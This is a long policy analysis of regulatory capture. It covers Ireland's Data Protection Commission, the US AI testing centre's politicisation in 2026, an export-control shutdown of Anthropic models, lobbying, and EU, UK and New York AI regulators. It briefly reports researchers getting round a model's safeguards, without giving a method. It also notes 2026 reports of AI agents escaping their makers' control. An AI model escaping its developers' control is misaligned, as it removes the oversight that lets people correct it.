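Privacy groups complain most often about delay. In January 2020 the DPC opened an inquiry into how the dating app Tinder handled users' requests about their data. Almost seven years later, in November 2026, it announced an €11 million fine for Tinder's owner (Data Protection Commission, 2026). In 2018 a man complained that Facebook would not give him the data it held about him in an internal database. By May 2026 the DPC had reached only a preliminary draft decision. Delay benefits a company that can keep using the data in the meantime.

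However, the DPC can be just as slow when no technology firm is involved. It took until June 2026 to decide a case about a ransomware attack that an Irish public hospital had detected in November 2018. A hospital has far less influence than Meta, so a shortage of staff or cumbersome procedures probably explain part of the delay.

Critics also say the fines are too small. In January 2023 the DPC fined Meta €390 million over advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The Austrian privacy group noyb said in its *Letter on DPC Meta Fine* (2023) that Meta's unlawful revenue far exceeded the GDPR's maximum fine of 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

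The allegation closest to capture comes from Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who co-founded noyb. He said that the DPC had held ten confidential meetings with Meta and cooperated with it on a way around the GDPR's consent rules, Computer Weekly reported. Documents that noyb obtained showed that, after noyb complained about Facebook, the DPC had also proposed EU guideline wording that would have benefited the company. Other regulators rejected the wording.

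If Schrems is right, this evidence partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, because it links the company's own efforts to a position the regulator then took. But Schrems was the DPC's opponent in the dispute, and regulators often meet companies before product launches. The DPC also defended Meta's legal argument openly, so its officials may simply have found it convincing.

### The DPC's defence

The DPC can point to the roughly €4.5 billion in fines it had imposed by September 2026, a total reported in The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Its own proposed fines have not always been low either. For Instagram's handling of children's data, it proposed between €202 million and €405 million, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, and the final fine in 2022 was €405 million. In the case about Facebook's internal database, it used one man's complaint to examine Meta's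 general practice, and its preliminary draft included fines of up to €430 million. The High Court rejected Meta's argument that this exceeded the DPC's powers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026).

The DPC also says its decisions have to survive in court. When Italy's regulator wanted it to treat one of WhatsApp's breaches as deliberate, the DPC replied that this would add "an unnecessary element of risk" if the company sued, according to the European Data Protection Board (2021). The utility commissioners Leaver studied were similarly wary of a company's complaints.

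By February 2026, companies had brought long court challenges against all but two of the DPC's completed investigations, according to Foo (2026), in *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine*. The DPC had collected only €17.5 million, less than 0.5%, of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020, because an Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable. Careful procedure has not got the fines paid quickly, though careless decisions might have been overturned in court.

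The courts have also delayed the DPC's orders. In 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and told it to stop giving staff in China access to Europeans' data. The High Court suspended the decision while TikTok appealed, and the regulator challenged the suspension in the Supreme Court, according to the Dublin law firm Matheson. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)).

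### How other regulators can overrule the DPC

The GDPR contains a counterweight for cases that affect people in several countries:

1. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. For Facebook there were 47, from across the EU as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Germany alone has more than a dozen.
2. The other regulators have four weeks to object. They can dispute whether the company broke the law or whether the penalty fits, and they must explain what harm the draft would do to people's rights.
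3. The DPC can revise its draft. If it refuses and no compromise emerges, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where the heads of the national regulators sit.
4. The Board rules on the objections by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach two-thirds in time.
5. The DPC issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling, but it sets the exact amount of any fine itself.

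To defeat this system, a company would have to win over many regulators, most of them in countries that do not depend on its taxes. The Board has sharply raised the DPC's proposed penalties in several cases.

| Case | DPC's proposal | Final penalty | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million | The EU's General Court rejected WhatsApp's case against the Board in 2022. The Court of Justice revived it in February 2026 without deciding who was right. |
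| Facebook and Instagram advertising, January 2023 | Up to €59 million | €390 million | Meta sued the Board. The DPC also sued the Board over an order to investigate further, and lost in January 2025. |
| Facebook's data transfers to the US, May 2023 | No fine, but an order to suspend transfers | €1.2 billion, the suspension, and an order on data already sent | The Irish High Court briefly delayed the suspension. Meta's case against the Board could proceed after the February 2026 ruling. |

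The WhatsApp case concerned the company's failure to explain clearly how it used people's data. Hunton (2021) reports that eight regulators objected to the DPC's draft decision. The DPC had used the company's turnover only to check that the fine stayed under the legal maximum. The Board ruled that the whole Facebook group's turnover should also affect the size of the fine. Facebook took in about $86 billion in 2020, so €50 million was roughly six hours' revenue. A German regulator called the proposed fine "barely noticeable".

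The advertising case was also a dispute about the law. On the day the GDPR took effect, Meta stopped relying on users' consent for most uses of their data and argued instead that personalised advertising was part of its contract with them. The DPC thought the GDPR allowed this in principle, but regulators in ten countries disagreed. The Board sided with the objectors on the law and ordered higher fines because it found the proposed ones too weak to deter, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023). The ruling removed Meta's legal basis for its advertising, which was probably worth more to the company than the fines.

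In the transfers case, the DPC found that Facebook had kept sending Europeans' data to the US after a 2020 court ruling that such transfers could expose the data to American surveillance. It proposed suspending the transfers but not imposing a fine, reasoning that a fine would not deter Meta any further and that the company had acted in good faith under rules that the courts only later clarified (European Data Protection Board, 2023). Regulators in Austria, Germany, Spain and France objected. The Austrian regulator warned that other companies might decide that breaking the law was cheaper than obeying it.

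The DPC proposed fines of at most €109 million in total in these cases, and the final fines came to about €1.8 billion. Without the other regulators, the €4.5 billion total would be more than a third smaller.

This does not prove that Meta had captured the DPC. The Data Protection Commission (2023) noted that only four of the 47 regulators in the transfers case objected to the lack of a fine. Some of the others, though, may not have had time to study the draft. The suspension the DPC proposed was itself severe. Meta said it would lose about €664 million in revenue if the order took effect without delay, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook owner granted stay on order that it suspend Europe-US data transfers* (2023). But Meta never had to stop the transfers, because the European Commission approved a new legal basis for them that July.

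### What the other regulators cannot fix

The Board depends on the evidence the DPC gathers. In the advertising case, the complainant said that Meta also used sensitive data, which includes information about health and political opinions. The DPC had not examined this claim, so the Board lacked the facts to rule on it and ordered a new investigation.

The DPC went to court to have that order cancelled. In its account of the *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the DPC says the Board cannot tell an independent regulator to start an "open-ended and speculative investigation". The DPC was using its independence as an argument against a body that was trying to make it stricter with a company. The General Court dismissed the case in January 2025 and ordered the DPC to pay the Board's legal costs (The Irish Times, *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board*,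 2025).

The Board also normally has to wait for the lead authority's draft decision, so most cases proceed at that authority's pace. Norway's regulator used an urgent procedure that avoids this wait in 2023 to obtain a Europe-wide ban on one form of Meta's advertising.

The WhatsApp ruling of February 2026 lets companies contest the same fine in two court systems. The General Court had held that WhatsApp could sue only the DPC, in Ireland, because the Board's decision was only an intermediate step. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. Its *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021* (2026) explains that the Board's decision directly affected WhatsApp because it bound the DPC and left it no choice about the breaches. However, a clear ruling on how the Board may raise fines would help to settle other appeals, including the one over the €1.2 billion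 fine, which Newman (2026), in *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, calls the highest in the GDPR's history.

The EU has also tried to reduce the delays with Regulation 2025/2518, which harmonises how national regulators handle cross-border cases and sets deadlines for them. An ordinary investigation should take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The investigation into Tinder took 82 months. The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, but regulators need not apply it until 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). It will cover only complaints and investigations that begin after that date, so it will not speed up the DPC's existing cases. It does not limit how long the courts may take, and the FDA's experience suggests that deadlines can lead to worse decisions.

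### A commissioner from Meta

In September 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as one of the DPC's three commissioners. Sweeney worked for Meta from 2015 to 2021, first as Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland and then in charge of WhatsApp's public policy in Europe. She later worked for the payments company Stripe. Her five-year term at the DPC began on 13 October.

The objections concerned the selection process as well as her career. The interview panel included a lawyer who had worked for large technology firms, and another candidate had formally complained about this, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*. PYMNTS (2025) reported that more than 40 campaign groups wrote to the EU's justice commissioner to protest. Two weeks later the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group,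 complained to the European Commission that Ireland had not done enough to ensure an independent and impartial process. It also criticised the panel for having no technical experts.

The Irish Department of Justice said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment, which the state's Public Appointments Service had handled. A European Commission spokesperson said that EU law requires data protection commissioners to have suitable qualifications and experience, but that the Commission has no power over their appointment (Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025)). National governments therefore control the appointments, even though EU law protects the people they choose.

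A former colleague argued in the Irish Examiner that Sweeney's knowledge of Meta could make her a powerful asset to the regulator. Sweeney answered the criticism at a privacy conference in 2026, a day after Schrems had called the appointment "mind-blowing" there (IAPP's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (2026)). Most research on the revolving door follows officials who leave for industry, and its results conflict, so it offers limited help in assessing her case. The concern about her is closer to what Kwak calls cultural capture. She left Meta four years before joining the DPC and is one of three commissioners. Other regulators can challenge the DPC's draft decisions on Meta but have less influence over which cases it opens.

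### Training AI on personal data

The DPC has handled AI training mostly through negotiation. In July 2024 the social network X let its AI chatbot, Grok, train on users' public posts. The DPC went to court to stop the training, then dropped the case a few weeks later when X agreed to permanent limits on its use of Europeans' data, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*. Meta postponed a similar plan in 2024 at the DPC's request and went ahead in 2025, after making it easier for users to object.

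In April 2025 the DPC also opened a formal inquiry into whether X had broken the law by training Grok on public posts (Data Protection Commission, 2025). In February 2026 it opened another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users apparently made with Grok.

AI agents that can read a user's email raise a further problem, because they also see messages from people who never agreed to this. After a request from the DPC, X confirmed in November 2026 that it had stopped training on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

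On 4 December the DPC announced that several companies had promised not to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach. The companies had planned to do this, but the DPC told them it would break the GDPR. Some also made commitments about health and other sensitive data, on which talks continue (Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026)).

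These talks took weeks and stopped several companies from starting the practice, which a fine six years later could not have done. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish the terms of their promises, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are keeping them. The DPC says it is working with other European regulators, but they can formally object only to a draft decision, and a company's promise does not lead to one. An AI safety regulator would probably settle many problems in private talks too. Other regulators could check those settlements only if the law let them review commitments as well as decisions.

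## The US government's AI testing centre

Irish ministers may not give orders to the Data Protection Commission (DPC), but the US government's main office for testing advanced AI models has no such protection. It is part of the Commerce Department, Congress has never written its duties into law, and the White House can replace its director within days. If insulation from politicians makes capture easier, this office should be hard for AI developers to capture.

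### From safety to super intelligence

The Commerce Department set up the office in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The office then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

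The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Its staff evaluate models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also help companies write voluntary standards, and they are supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

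That comes close to a dual mandate, although it rests on the administration's policy rather than a statute. If the centre reported that an American model was dangerous, the report would give foreign governments an argument for the rules the centre is supposed to resist.

Testing depends on the developer signing a voluntary agreement that lets the centre's staff examine its model, often before release. The staff tell the company what they found, and until June 2026 they also published some of their results. The company can release the model whatever the tests show. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden years, and Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI made agreements later. In May 2026 the Commerce Department deleted its web description of the three later agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

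Congress gives the centre only $10 million a year, though a loan from a federal technology fund raised its 2026 budget to about $15 million. Anthropic's last private funding round raised $65 billion, or 6,500 times the centre's annual appropriation. Despite the small budget, Transformer describes the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical people in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. The centre depends on companies for information more because its staff need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model than because they lack expertise.

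### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was out after four days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The department says it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

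Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

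There is no sign that the White House was applying a general ban on directors who come straight from a developer, though such a ban would be defensible because it would close one side of the revolving door. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been its AI czar until March. The objection seems to have been to one company, so control by politicians explains Burns's removal better than capture does. A competitor of Anthropic's might have welcomed the removal, but nobody has reported that one asked for it.

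His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was running it alongside the rest of the institute. Fall's departure alone is not evidence of capture, political control or rivalry between firms, but the long vacancy left the centre without a full-time leader to argue for it when other officials took over its work.

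### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber risks of advanced models. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration had abandoned that draft two weeks earlier, after the industry complained of overregulation. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, played a key part in the delay and dropped his opposition once the window was 30 days.

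Of the changes to federal AI oversight in 2026, this one looks most like industry influence, because the companies objected and the policy then moved their way. It still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Trump said he was worried about stifling innovation, which he could have believed without industry prompting, and nobody has shown that the public needed 90 days of testing rather than 30. The episode also involved influence over the president rather than the centre.

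The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to design classified tests. The Commerce Department only had to be consulted. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the order took effect. The reported reason was concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

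That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do may help an attacker. But the centre could have left out the dangerous details and published the rest. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the order as part of a fight inside the administration that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross were winning. Some officials thought a new group was getting work the centre already did.

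The developers do not seem to have asked for the silence. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week before. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that its research helps American companies (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). Even so, the silence benefits any developer whose model does badly in the tests.

The centre may also be disclosing its findings unevenly. It earlier published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including their security weaknesses. Its page now lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that China's Z.ai released two weeks after the executive order. One assessment is not enough to show a policy. But if the centre goes on publishing only its findings on Chinese models, Americans will learn about the flaws of foreign products but not of the ones most of them use. That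 would benefit American developers commercially, whether or not they sought it.

The rules for the new testing programme, which the administration finished in August, are also secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

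### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April. The model could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, for use in repairing their own systems. In June the company released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
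| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Bessent that Amazon researchers have got round its safeguards |
| 12 June, early afternoon | The administration gives Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw its models |
| 12 June, after 5 p.m. | Lutnick orders Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes both models offline |
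| Late June | A few American cybersecurity firms regain access to Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |

The order was a letter to a single company, Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export law. Under that law, letting a foreigner use a controlled product counts as exporting it, even if the foreigner is in California or works for the company. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

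An obvious suspicion is that rivalry between companies played a part. At least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). If competitors used the government to remove a better product from the market, that would be capture of the kind Stigler described in licensed industries. But it's not public who the other callers were or what they asked for. Amazon sells its own AI models, yet it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent that the other leading models worried him as well.

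The security agencies had their own reasons. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, of having ties to China. Other news reports named a firm, which denied any such link. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This makes it less likely that the companies' calls were the whole cause, although they evidently determined the timing.

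Others saw the order as political punishment. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model frightened the administration and links the order to the feud with Anthropic. The administration's allies denied any connection. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion because the researchers had only asked the questions a defender would ask. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

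Later in June the government also asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That is evidence against the view that the administration was only retaliating, though a request is much milder than a 90-minute ultimatum.

The testing centre had little to do with these events. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring the models.

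Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that under the terms, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use, and cooperate with the government on how it handles future models. Lutnick kept the power to bring the restrictions back. An ordinary regulator might have imposed these sensible safety conditions, but it would normally have given its reasons, applied the same conditions to other companies, and left Anthropic a clear route of appeal.

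Capture theory explains little about such a system, in which firms and politicians have equal reason to fear each other. One person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" from now on. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in an industry that had heavily backed Trump now longed for Biden-style regulation. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort's model would predict this, since it treats steady policy as the main benefit of an independent regulator. So a developer that asks for an insulated regulator is not necessarily planning to capture it.

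### Closer to the president

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently become an informal boss to the centre's officials (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry.

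Defenders of the change say that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The gain in prominence is plausible. In June the people making the decision hardly used the centre's expertise and test results. If the centre reported to the White House, it might at least be present when such decisions are made.

The centre's funding is more doubtful, because Congress appropriates it. Members of the House science committee tried in June to authorise closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule limited the amount in their AI Security and Innovation Act to $20 million. The White House has been able to ask Congress for more since January 2025, but in November 2026 the appropriation was still $10 million.

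The report adds a route for industry influence. The draft executive order changed after companies complained to the White House, and the staff who test those companies' models now informally answer to the White House too. The report does not show capture, since no one has produced an example of the White House changing a finding.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would also write the centre's present duties into law, so that a later administration could not abolish it by renaming or ignoring it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect a director with real regulatory power from dismissal, but it could order the centre to run tests and publish them. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered the Energy, War or State departments, because the main job of NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, is to promote economic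 growth.

### How developers press on government

The 2026 events involve a few powerful people, and reporters know about them mostly from anonymous sources. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took a wider view in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewing 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture in the United States and how the industry was trying to bring them about. They define capture much as Carpenter and Moss do.

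| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what officials get to know | 9 |
| Status: officials deferring to people they look up to | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing what journalists report | 7 |

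The experts mostly feared weak rules or none at all, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The interviews show how many experts mentioned each channel of influence, but they don't measure its effect. The experts may also have been readier to suspect the companies because none of them came from one. The revolving door, which dominates the research on banks, was notably absent from the top six channels.

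Most of these channels work whether or not voters can influence the regulator. A commissioner with a seven-year term reads the same newspapers and academic papers as one the president can dismiss. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building expertise inside government and outside the industry, and funding research without the firms' money.

One possible channel for capture, public comments on planned rules, looks weaker on closer inspection. Federal agencies normally invite written comments when they plan a rule, and a common worry is that companies will flood them with technical material nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly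 more research and law than businesses did.

This is a good sign for public consultation, but a limited one. A citation count leaves out companies' private data and doesn't show who persuaded the agency. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules. The study also captures little of what ordinary people submitted. It dropped 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, because such short comments rarely contain much substance.

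More importantly, the decisions of June 2026 never went through public comment. Amazon gave its warning by telephone, and the 90-day window shrank to 30 days before the public had an order to comment on. An AI agency that had to follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure would give campaigners and academics a chance to comment, which they did not have here.

People move between the firms and the government in both directions, and the centre would struggle to do its work if they didn't. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Christiano had worked at OpenAI some years before he joined the centre. Sacks came from venture capital and kept an advisory role in the administration after he stepped down as AI czar. In October 2025, while still czar, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" because the company supported AI regulation. The charge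 was that strict rules would burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, as Stigler would have expected. Anthropic's critics and supporters can both allege capture, but neither side has come close to proving it.

### Lobbyists and election money

Companies' spending on lobbyists has grown fast from a small base. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry organisations had hired 85% of them. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. These disclosures may not include a chief executive's call to a cabinet secretary, and they don't include donations. The Brennan Center notes that some developers gave large sums to Trump or to projects linked to him while asking his administration for exemptions from regulation.

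Far more money goes into election campaigns over AI policy than into the testing centre. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates who favour light regulation. It started with more than $100 million, ten times what Congress gives the testing centre each year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

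AI money is on both sides, though in unequal amounts. In the utility elections, by contrast, companies mostly faced environmental groups with smaller budgets. Competition between AI firms might protect the public a little, if one side's advertising reveals what the other would like to hide. It would not help on questions where the firms agree, and a candidate who wants rules that every developer dislikes has no rich backer.

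Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee, whose advertisements in the 2024 elections mostly did not mention cryptocurrency. A committee can attack a candidate over crime or immigration and never raise the issue behind its spending. The politicians who win will know why it spent the money, even if voters don't. This kind of spending works best when voters pay little attention to the issue.

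### What voters want and what they can see

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Both polls came before 2026, when reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control added to public anxiety.

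Voters can support a policy in polls without changing their vote over it. In an invented example, 80 of 100 voters want strict AI rules, but only two would switch parties over them. A committee that dislikes such rules can pay for advertisements about crime that move three voters. A candidate who supports the rules then gains two votes and loses three, although four-fifths of the electorate agrees with the candidate. Stigler made the same argument about import quotas. The remedy is the one Levine and Forrence describe, because the candidate gains more votes than they lose once four or five people care enough about the rules to switch.

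The November 2026 elections suggest that people care about AI's effect on power bills and about data centres, which were both issues in several of the utility races. But none of the officials in those races has any say over whether an AI model is safe to release.

National politicians responded to the public's anxiety about AI agents. In September, weeks before the midterm elections, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. He then announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Both steps resemble the nearly nominal supervision that Olney told a railway president not to fear in 1892, though it is too early to call either empty.

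Elections are therefore a weak check on AI developers for now. Congress has more direct means, and in August its members began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports, which they could do only because they knew it had published them before.

The president's staff can choose the testing centre's director, set its priorities and decide when it stays silent, while voters cannot find out how any American model has performed in its tests since June. Political control made the centre accountable to the White House, but its accountability to voters depends on what it may publish. A law requiring it to publish its results within a fixed time, without the dangerous details, would do more for electoral accountability than the president's power to dismiss its director.

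## AI oversight bodies in the EU, the UK and New York

The US testing centre can examine an unreleased model only with the developer's permission, and the White House can replace its director within days. The European Union, the United Kingdom and New York State have designed their AI oversight bodies differently, but politicians, or officials who answer to them, can still replace the head of each. None of the three therefore has the legal independence of Ireland's data protection regulator. They differ much more in what they can make a developer do than in how independent they are.

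| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | New York's new office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the head | The European Commission | The UK technology ministry | The state's financial superintendent, whom the governor appoints |
| Who pays | The EU budget | UK taxpayers | Large AI developers, through a levy |
| Powers over developers | Demand information, test models, order changes; the Commission can fine | None | Make rules, collect reports and enforce some duties; the attorney general can sue |
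| Staff | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Researchers, many from universities and AI developers | Not yet known |
| Can it see a model without consent? | Yes, since August 2026 | No | It relies on documents and reports |

### A regulator inside the European Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can move the office's director to another post as it can any senior official. Voters have little control over the Commission, because national governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament can dismiss them only all together, by a two-thirds majority. But no law protects the office from the commissioners, who have something like a dual mandate because they also want Europe to attract AI investment.

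Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. The office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other records.
2. If those are not enough, or if the office's Scientific Panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include the source code.
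3. The office can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is itself an offence. If a company offers to change its behaviour, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. As with the Irish regulator's private settlements, outsiders could check the result only if the Commission published the terms.

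Without these powers, the office had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026.

Staff numbers may limit how much the AI Office can do. Over 40 of its more than 140 employees work in the AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office can also draw on the 60 independent experts of its Scientific Panel, and it has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

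Christoph sees it as a strength that the Commission alone enforces the rules on these models, because national privacy regulators have been slow and uneven. But this also leaves companies with only one authority to win over. Regulators in other countries forced Ireland to raise several of its privacy fines, but no other regulator can make the Commission raise a fine under these rules.

### Who shaped the code of practice

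The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. A company can sign the code as a simple way to show that it obeys the law, or prove its compliance some other way. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code, with comments from about 1,000 participants. It published the final version in July 2025.

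During the drafting, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the companies that build the models attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said the Commission did not send them the minutes it had promised. In their own meetings, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand and vote on which ones the chairs would answer. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

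The Commission rejected this account. Its spokesperson told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. Google had made the opposite complaint, that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. The law explains some of the developers' advantage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives developers the leading role in drawing up the code and other groups a supporting one, so officials who met developers more often were partly doing what legislators had asked.

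The strongest evidence of influence is a change to the list of risks that developers must check for. The second draft would have required them to check their models for "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft each sent papers to EU governments asking, in identical wording, for this risk to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. That draft also softened copyright rules that the companies disliked. Instead of having to check the legality of datasets bought from others, developers would have to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

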